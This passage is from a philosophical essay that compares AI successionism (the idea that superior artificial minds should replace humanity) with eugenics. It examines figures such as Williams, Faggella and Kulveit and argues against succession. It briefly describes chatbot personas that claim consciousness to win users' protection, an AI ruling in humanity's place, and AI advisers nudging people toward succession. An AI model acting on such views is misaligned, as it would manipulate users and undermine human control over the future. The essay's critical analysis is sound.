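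Hoche's example shows the danger of being too confident that others feel nothing. He declared his patients mentally dead from the outside, and the doctors who later killed patients like them could rely on his authority. If we treat a machine kindly and it feels nothing, we waste some effort, but if we treat it as a tool and it suffers, we do something terrible, perhaps to millions of copies. So it makes sense to give machines some protection even while we doubt that they are sentient.

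The example of ten billion future lives showed that doubt about whether machines are sentient also counts against replacing humanity with them, since a mistake could never be corrected. This doubt is therefore a better reason to grant machines some moral status than to replace humanity with them.

### Preferring humans

Many people would reject replacement even if they were sure that the machines could feel and would live better than we do, because they want there to be humans. Williams defends this preference against the charge of prejudice. He says that people who favour humans need only think humans are more important to us, not more important to the universe, as critics suppose. The universe has no point of view. If we hear that there are people in a burning building, we try to rescue them without asking how intelligent or self-aware they are.

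Critics want to replace "it's a human being" with a better reason for moral concern, such as self-awareness. Williams asks why self-awareness should count. If it counts because we value it, then being human should count too, since we also value human beings. If it counts because a world with more of it is simply better, critics are relying on the cosmic point of view that he rejects.

The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* reply that critics don't need a cosmic point of view. People who say that an animal's pain matters as much as a human's are also speaking from a human point of view. The notes add that we would do less to rescue someone in a permanent vegetative state, so mental capacities do affect what we do. Williams shows that a preference for humans isn't a confusion, but he still needs to show that it is a good preference.

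Williams tries to do this by imagining aliens who are kind, reasonable and much better than us at running peaceful societies. They propose to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. He asks whether opponents of speciesism would join them on principle. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) quotes the end of his essay, where he asks "Which side are you on?" and warns that hopes of improving ourselves can come close to self-hatred.

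Grau describes two replies to Williams. Singer says that he would be on the side "that does what is right", even if a fair judge found that only the removal of our species could prevent much greater injustice and misery. Savulescu thinks we might have reason to create "vastly superior lives" instead of continuing the human line, though self-interest could justify resistance. As Grau objects, this doesn't answer Williams, who wanted to know whether resistance could be morally right. Singer's reply is more direct, but it doesn't help Shiller much, because Singer would accept the end of humanity only to prevent something much worse, not to make room for something better, as Shiller would.

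Nina Panickssery, in *Why I am not a successionist*, defends the preference more personally. She concedes that a definition of value that requires biological humans would be hard to justify, but she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits. She would not sterilize or kill her relatives to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people. She would accept very gradual change, provided that each generation came from the last and approved of the next. Humans descended from apes in roughly this way. She would call it replacement if the apes had raised llamas for meat, and the llamas had become wise, peacefully sterilized the apes and taken over.

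One reader replied that he also has an inborn urge to hurt people who oppose him and works hard to suppress it. He is right that an inborn preference isn't automatically good. But he suppresses that urge because it harms people, and Panickssery's love for her family doesn't have to harm anyone.

Robin Hanson uses the argument from kinship in favour of AIs. In a passage that Ćirković quotes, he calls future AIs "literally our descendants" and says that natural selection does not support favouring our own generation over later ones. But natural selection doesn't determine what is moral, and a machine that carries none of our genes is a descendant only in a loose sense. A couple may come to love a machine as their child, as some people love adopted children, but this gives them no reason to want everyone else's children to be machines.

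### The same defence for race

A more serious objection is that racists have defended themselves in much the same way. Segregationists said they merely preferred their own kind, and Galton boasted that eugenics encouraged "love and interest in family and race". In this respect, people who want humanity to continue because it is theirs resemble eugenicists more closely than Shiller does.

Williams replies that racists rarely gave "he's black" as their whole reason. When they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about intelligence or character, whereas "it's a human being" seems to work as a reason without such support. Savulescu objects that racists could have done without the false claims. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these prejudices have actually worked, and that a fact about us can be deep even if it could have been otherwise. But Williams's distinction helps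 to explain the history of racism more than it explains why racism is wrong, since a landlord who turned away black tenants and honestly said that he just preferred white ones would still be doing wrong.

A better reply is that loyalty is acceptable only within limits. A mother may pay for violin lessons for her own daughter and not for her neighbour's daughter, but she may not steal the neighbour's medicine. Segregation broke those limits, but the wish for human descendants need not, as the reply to Shiller's comparison with racial bias showed. People could respect the claims of any machines that exist while continuing to have children. Panickssery wants everyone to be free to prefer their own family, rather than asking them to prefer hers, and artificial minds could have the same freedom.

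Alexander thinks it would be very strange to call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out her people. His example involves violence, but it would be just as strange to call her racist for hoping her people would still exist in 500 years. White nationalists also say they only want their people to survive, but they usually want to control where other people live and whom they marry, which goes beyond acceptable loyalty.

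These limits are harder to respect when people and machines need the same thing. Suppose a power shortage forces a city to choose between a hospital and a data centre running a thousand sentient minds that would be lost without electricity. If those minds have full status, choosing the hospital merely because its patients are human means giving that fact some weight against the machines' lives. Grau holds that being human can matter morally, but he doesn't try to say how much. People can avoid many such choices by not creating more minds than they can support.

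## Who decides which beings are worth having

Even if machines could matter morally, someone would have to judge whether they should replace people. This is the second way succession resembles eugenics. Eugenicists left the judgement of human worth to a few experts and officials. Successionists need someone to say which artificial minds would deserve to inherit the world, and many of those who have offered an answer build AI, invest in it or study it for a living.

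### Experts on other people's families

In Virginia, an institution's own board approved sterilizations, and in Germany's eugenics courts, physicians outnumbered judges. The people whose worth was being judged had no say in what counted as a defect.

The biologist Charles Davenport founded the Eugenics Record Office in New York State in 1910. His fieldworkers drew up family pedigrees, often relying on gossip about relatives they had never met. If a trait kept appearing in a family, Davenport tended to assume that it was genetic. In 1915 he concluded that "nomadism", an urge to wander that he saw in vagrants, probably came from a single hereditary factor. He later explained naval officers' love of the sea in much the same way. By this method, he could have attributed almost anything that runs in families to genes, including poverty, since poor parents usually raise poor children whatever their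 genes are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that supporters of eugenic policies knew that environment mattered too, but weren't very concerned with separating its effects from those of heredity.

A court could have exposed such weak evidence, but nobody challenged it at Carrie Buck's trial. Harry Laughlin, who ran Davenport's office, declared in writing that her supposed feeble-mindedness was hereditary, although he had never met her. A social worker testified that Buck's baby, Vivian, had a look that was "not quite normal". Buck's lawyer, a former board member of the institution that wanted to sterilize her, called no witnesses to dispute this evidence. The Supreme Court counted Vivian as the third generation of "imbeciles". She later made her school's honour roll, and died at eight.

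### Why the errors lasted

Allen Buchanan's 2007 article "Institutions, Beliefs and Ethics" tries to explain such failures, using eugenics as a case study. Buchanan thinks false beliefs were a large part of what went wrong. The common explanation, that eugenicists had bad values and in particular cared too much about society and too little about individuals, leaves this out. Many supporters of eugenics had ordinary values, such as wanting less disease and a better life for the next generation, but they also had false beliefs about heredity and about the danger that humanity would degenerate. Someone who sincerely believed in that danger could see sterilization as an emergency measure like quarantine. Justice Holmes reasoned this way when he compared sterilization with vaccination.

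Buchanan argues that part of the moral failure lay in how people formed their beliefs. The public trusted scientists and physicians more than the evidence justified, and the institutions that should have checked their claims often repeated them instead. The geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, for example, privately withdrew from a eugenics committee around 1915 because he objected to its reckless claims, but he didn't criticize the movement in print until 1925. In those ten years many states, including Virginia, passed sterilization laws.

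This explains how decent people could support a cruel policy better than it explains why they believed such poor evidence. Cavaliere points out that the false beliefs fitted the racist, sexist and ableist views many people already held. Better science was therefore not enough to stop the practice. When Utah's legislators could no longer rely on heredity, they justified sterilization on other grounds.

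Successionists also rely on factual beliefs, above all that machines can feel and that their lives would go better than ours. Those beliefs are harder to check than Davenport's were. Geneticists could test whether a trait followed the pattern he predicted, and they eventually showed that most of his claims were wrong. There is no agreed test for whether a machine feels anything, so a mistake about machines could last much longer than the mistakes of eugenics did.

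### Faggella's criteria

Daniel Faggella has described a good successor in more detail than most successionists have. His "worthy successor" is an intelligence that you would gladly allow to determine the future of life in humanity's place. In a passage that Torres quotes, he adds that it should have "more capability, intelligence, ability to survive" and moral value than all of humanity. He also says it must have consciousness and autopoiesis. In biology, autopoiesis is a system's ability to produce and maintain itself, but Faggella uses the term for the power to keep developing new abilities and new kinds of experience.

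Much of this list concerns power. Capability, intelligence and the ability to survive would help a being prevail over others, but they don't make its life good or its rule just. "Moral value" is supposed to cover that, but it is the vaguest item on the list. The definition also depends on what "you" would gladly prefer, but "you" is undefined. If it means Faggella, one man's preference decides the matter, and if it means everyone, a successor isn't worthy until billions of people want it, which may never happen.

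Faggella puts the question to guests on his podcast, The Trajectory. Its "Worthy Successor" series is about which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity", according to The Trajectory's *Joscha Bach*. His guests give different answers. According to the title of The Trajectory's *Martin Rees*, an interview with the British cosmologist, we should step aside if the machines are conscious. But humans are conscious too, so consciousness alone can't be a reason for one kind of being to make way for another. In The Trajectory's *Joe Carlsmith*, the successor is instead a wiser civilization that uses AI, not a particular kind of being chosen in advance.

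To his credit, Faggella lets his guests disagree with him, and their disagreement suggests that nobody is an expert on this question. Davenport knew a great deal about canaries, and people wrongly took this as a qualification to judge families. Knowing how to train a neural network is no better a qualification for judging which beings should exist. Richard Sutton told Jacobin (*Can Humanity Survive AI?*, 2024) that biological extinction is "not the point", because our understanding and consciousness could continue without "meat humans". Yoshua Bengio, whose work was fundamental to deep learning, responded that people with such views are "playing dice with humanity's future" and that he thinks this should be a crime. Both men are eminent in the same field, so technical knowledge can't explain their disagreement.

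### San Francisco and New York

Faggella held a symposium on worthy successors in a San Francisco mansion in June 2025. About 100 people attended, according to Kylie Robison's report for Wired. Faggella, as quoted by Torres, said the guests included founders of AI companies, researchers from every leading Western lab and most of the major philosophers of artificial general intelligence. The writer Ginevra Davis told them that it might be impossible to translate human values into AI, and that people should instead build systems that can seek universal values nobody has yet discovered. The philosopher Michael Edward Johnson warned that people who build AI without understanding consciousness may enslave a system that can suffer or trust one that can't. Faggella told Robison that he wasn't campaigning for the destruction of humanity and that, if anything, he wanted AI to progress more slowly.

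A second, invitation-only symposium took place at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Sigal Samuel, who attended for Vox, writes that attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that help shape US government AI policy. Faggella argued that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and asked why we shouldn't pass the flame to AI if AI could carry it further. The audience applauded loudly after he told them they could tie their moral hopes forever "to 23 chromosomes" or ask larger questions.

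Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the same symposium that he wanted AI to remain a tool that helps humans flourish. Faggella called him brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. So attending didn't mean agreeing. Some guests were transhumanists who hoped humanity would continue in a much altered form, while others wanted descendants who were no longer human.

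Unlike a eugenics board, the guests couldn't order anything to be done to anyone. People may discuss extreme ideas in private, and philosophers often do. Samuel had to agree to quote only the main speakers by name, because the others knew their views were taboo. This secrecy matters more when the people who hold such views work for companies trying to build such minds. Someone who designs a system while privately hoping it will replace its users has some influence over a decision those users don't know anyone is making.

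Samuel also argues that several rich supporters of these ideas want to escape the control of democratic governments. Verdon's company, for example, has taken money from Balaji Srinivasan, who promotes "network states", new communities that entrepreneurs would found outside existing political institutions. Neither promoting such communities nor investing in Verdon's company shows that Srinivasan wants humanity to end. But Buchanan's account of eugenics gives a reason to worry about people who hold a radical view of the future and also want fewer institutions able to overrule them.

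### What the public thinks

Samuel believes the average person would find the successionists' answers repugnant. She is probably right, but she cites no poll. Researchers have surveyed people on related questions, but they don't seem to have asked the public directly whether better artificial minds should replace humanity.

In "The Psychology of Existential Risk" (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked 2,507 people in Britain and the United States about human extinction. Participants thought people should prevent it, but most didn't regard a catastrophe that killed everyone as uniquely bad compared with one that killed most people and let the rest recover. They seemed to think mainly about the deaths. They were more likely to judge extinction uniquely bad when it meant losing a very good future. The study didn't mention artificial successors, so it doesn't show whether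 people would accept a very good future that belonged to machines.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on powerful AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI at all, or not until scientists had shown it to be safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported fast development without regulation. The institute may have chosen questions that suited its cause, but people who insist on controlling AI can hardly want a worthy successor, which would by definition make its own decisions.

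It is also unclear how many people in the AI industry are successionists. Torres considers the view close to the mainstream in Silicon Valley, and Samuel says that it isn't fringe. *Why I am not a successionist* reports the impression that a large part of the AI safety community would accept replacement by a sufficiently good AI. These are the impressions of people who oppose the idea, and none of them has counted how many people hold it.

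A large majority against succession would be a strong reason not to impose it, but it wouldn't prove successionists wrong about what is valuable. Majorities can share the errors of experts, especially when they learned about the subject from those experts. In a poll Fortune magazine published in 1937, about two thirds of Americans favoured sterilizing "mental defectives".

### An idea that suits the people who hold it

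Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2025 that successionism may spread for reasons that have little to do with whether it is true. He starts with a conflict that makes people who build AI uncomfortable. They want to believe that their work does good, but many also believe that it could leave humans dead or powerless. A developer could resolve the conflict by resigning, but it is easier to keep the job and adopt a story in which replacing humans is a good outcome and the developer is a hero of cosmic history.

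Kulveit thinks cultures continually recombine old ideas, such as the progress of evolution and the widening of moral concern, and that people tend to keep and repeat the combinations that relieve their discomfort. He doesn't claim that anyone invented successionism to do this. He adds that chatbots may help spread milder versions of it. A chatbot persona that claims to be conscious, or that forms a bond with its user, may lead the user to protect it and share its messages, so such personas become more common. They usually talk about partnership between humans and AI rather than replacement.

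One objection is that people can explain away almost any belief this way. Fear of AI may also spread partly because it is exciting to know a terrible secret that most people ignore, but that doesn't make the fear unfounded, and a comforting belief can also be true. Kulveit agrees that many ideas spread because they are useful or correct, such as the rule that drivers stop at a red light. But he thinks successionism doesn't help anyone predict events or cooperate, and that very few philosophers accept it, so its popularity among technologists needs another explanation. He has little evidence about individuals, though, and we would learn more from a survey of developers' beliefs before and after they entered the industry than from the theory.

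His account is most useful as a reason for outside scrutiny. Eugenics also benefited the people who promoted it. According to eugenics, educated professionals came from superior stock, and the movement gave some of them salaries and authority over others. These benefits didn't make the promoters' claims false, but they did make the promoters less likely to look for mistakes. AI developers who conclude that morality requires what they are already paid to build should ask people with nothing to gain from it to check their reasoning.

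### Leaving the choice to selection

Effective accelerationists can reply that nobody has to judge which beings are worth having, because competition will decide. Verdon calls the movement a "meta-religion" that involves "having faith" in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. In an interview with The Trajectory, John Smart argues that intelligence develops through constrained stages, from chemistry to biology to nervous systems to digital minds. Sutton, quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, goes further and says that succession to AI is "inevitable" and that we shouldn't resist it.

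This reply does separate accelerationists from eugenicists. Galton complained in his 1904 lecture that nature works "blindly, slowly, and ruthlessly", and wanted people to do the same work with foresight and kindness. Accelerationists, by contrast, distrust human judgement and want selection to replace it. In this respect they are closer to the social Darwinists, who thought governments shouldn't interfere with the struggle for existence, than to the officials who sterilized Carrie Buck.

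Selection always depends on conditions, and people set the conditions for AI. Developers choose what a system learns to do and which versions to discard. Customers choose what to buy, investors decide which companies can afford more computers, and governments decide what the law permits. Similarly, a breeder who keeps whichever dogs win a race hasn't left the outcome to nature, because she chose racing as the test.

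These conditions don't reward good lives. Suppose one system has a rich inner life and charges $3 for a task, while another feels nothing and does the task equally well for $1. Most customers would choose the cheaper system, and after enough purchases the world would be full of minds that feel nothing. Even a successionist who cares only about happiness should therefore want someone to intervene in the competition.

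The claim that succession is inevitable doesn't remove the choice either. We can prepare for something inevitable, as people prepare for death, but we don't need a reason to let it happen. If Sutton means his advice not to resist to change what people do, he assumes that resistance could have some effect. In that case people have to decide whether to resist, and they are partly responsible for what follows.

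On The Gray Area, a Vox podcast, Samuel discussed how successionism borrows from old religious ideas about salvation. People who trust in providence at least think that it is good. Verdon would need to show that the universe is developing in a good direction, and physics can't show that.

### Many choices or one

Defenders of liberal eugenics have a better answer to the question of who decides: parents should, each couple by its own values.

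Separate decisions limit the damage from mistakes. Suppose that any decision about what kind of being should exist has a 10 per cent chance of turning out badly. If a million couples each decide independently, about 100,000 decisions will turn out badly, and later parents can compare the results and choose differently. If humanity makes one decision for everyone, there is a 10 per cent chance that it turns out badly for everyone. The expected share of bad outcomes is the same, but in the second case nobody has chosen differently, so there are no other results to show what the mistake was.

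In practice, parents don't decide fully independently. They read the same articles, live with the same prejudices and get advice from the same clinics. Genetic counsellors have a policy of informing parents without steering them, called "non-directiveness", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some scholars consider this impossible and others undesirable. If nearly all parents choose alike, liberal eugenics loses part of its advantage. Even then, a couple who disagree with the majority can have a different sort of child, and that child's life may change other people's minds.

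Shiller's proposal also begins with separate choices, since each couple would decide whether to have an artificial child. But it reaches its goal only if everyone eventually makes the same choice, whereas embryo testing can serve its purpose even when parents choose differently. He could reply that artificial beings might vary more than humans do, so the future would contain many ideals of a good life. That is possible, and it would answer the complaint that succession must impose one kind of personality, but being human would no longer be an option.

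Faggella's successor would allow less variety. In the definition Torres quotes, it would "control the government" and determine the future of life. Many minds might disagree and restrain one another, but a single intelligence with that much power could enforce its own ideal more thoroughly than any eugenics board, including on other artificial minds. Carlsmith's idea of a wiser civilization is safer in this respect, because a civilization can contain people who think it has gone wrong.

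A company that built a sufficiently powerful AI could replace humanity without a state directing it, because it wouldn't need the surgeons and police that eugenic officials relied on. Keeping the state out would then be a poor safeguard, since governments are among the few bodies that could stop the company, and citizens can at least vote governments out. But a government could also build a successor to humanity, so public control is safer only if the public can exercise it.

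### Refusing and waiting

A successionist can point out that no option is neutral, because people who refuse succession, even by doing nothing, also affect which beings will exist. If humanity keeps the planet for itself, trillions of happy artificial minds may never live. Those minds have no vote in the decision, and the people who make it benefit from it.

This is true, but the two choices differ in other ways. Beings who never exist probably have no claim to be created, as the earlier discussion of Frick's view explained. Refusing to build successors is also usually temporary. The next generation can still build them, probably with a better understanding of consciousness, but it would not have that choice if this generation were replaced.

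Some people who are open to a posthuman future would therefore postpone the decision. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to navigate the arrival of very powerful AI, discusses "keeping our options open" in *Better Futures*. The methods it considers include slowing the growth of AI capabilities, preventing autocracy and making explicitly temporary commitments. The opposite is lock-in, in which an early decision fixes the future so firmly that later generations can't change it.

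Waiting is risky, because humanity might die out from some other cause before it decides. Suppose the chance of this is 1 in 10,000 each year. Suppose also that people deciding today whether to accept succession would have a 90 per cent chance of choosing rightly, and that further study would raise this to 95 per cent within a century but never higher.

| When people decide | Chance that humanity survives until then | Chance of choosing rightly if it does | Overall chance of a right choice |
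|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| In 100 years | 99% | 95% | 94% |
| In 1,000 years | 90% | 95% | 86% |

With these invented figures, waiting a century is best, and waiting a thousand years is worse than deciding now. A lower yearly risk would make a long wait less harmful, but waiting beyond the first century would still gain nothing, because further study would no longer improve the choice. If much of the risk came from the race to build AI, slowing that race would lower the risk. Every wrong choice also counts as equally bad in the table. If people could later correct a wrong refusal but not a wrong acceptance, the case for waiting would be stronger.

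It also matters who does the thinking during the wait. Eugenicists had several decades to reflect, and in that time their ideas gained support from universities, legislatures and the Supreme Court. More time helped only because some people kept objecting and others eventually listened. Reflection about succession could go wrong in the same way if the critics depended on AI companies for their jobs. It could also go wrong if people relied on AI systems for advice, since a system trained by successionists might recommend succession. Nobody could say in advance when the reflection would be complete, and those most eager for a successor would probably be the first to want to declare it complete.

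### What can be undone

Eugenics did permanent harm to the people it sterilized, but societies could still recognise that it was a mistake. Geneticists rejected its science, and governments repealed its laws. Sweden paid its victims, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that North Carolina, Virginia and California have passed laws to compensate theirs. These payments came late. Virginia did not agree until 2015 to pay $25,000 to each surviving victim, and Carrie Buck had died in 1983.

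Even this inadequate correction depended on survivors who described what had happened to them, historians who found the records, and legislators willing to condemn their predecessors. If humanity became extinct and the decision turned out to be wrong, no human would be left to do any of this. In this respect succession would be worse than eugenics, even if it came about gently. A society could stop a eugenic programme that had failed, but a failed succession might leave only machines that felt nothing, or a few rulers that nobody could remove.

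A successionist could answer that good successors would be able to correct the mistake. They would have our records, and they might be wiser than we are and more willing to admit a wrong. They could even store human embryos or genetic data and bring humans back, which would make extinction less final. This is a better reply than saying that nobody would be left to complain, but it works only if the successors turn out well, so it gives no protection when correction would matter most. The new humans would also grow up without human parents or a living human culture, and they could learn human languages only from recordings or machines. Their birth would depend on other beings giving up some of their own resources for them, which is the sacrifice that Shiller asks humans to make today.
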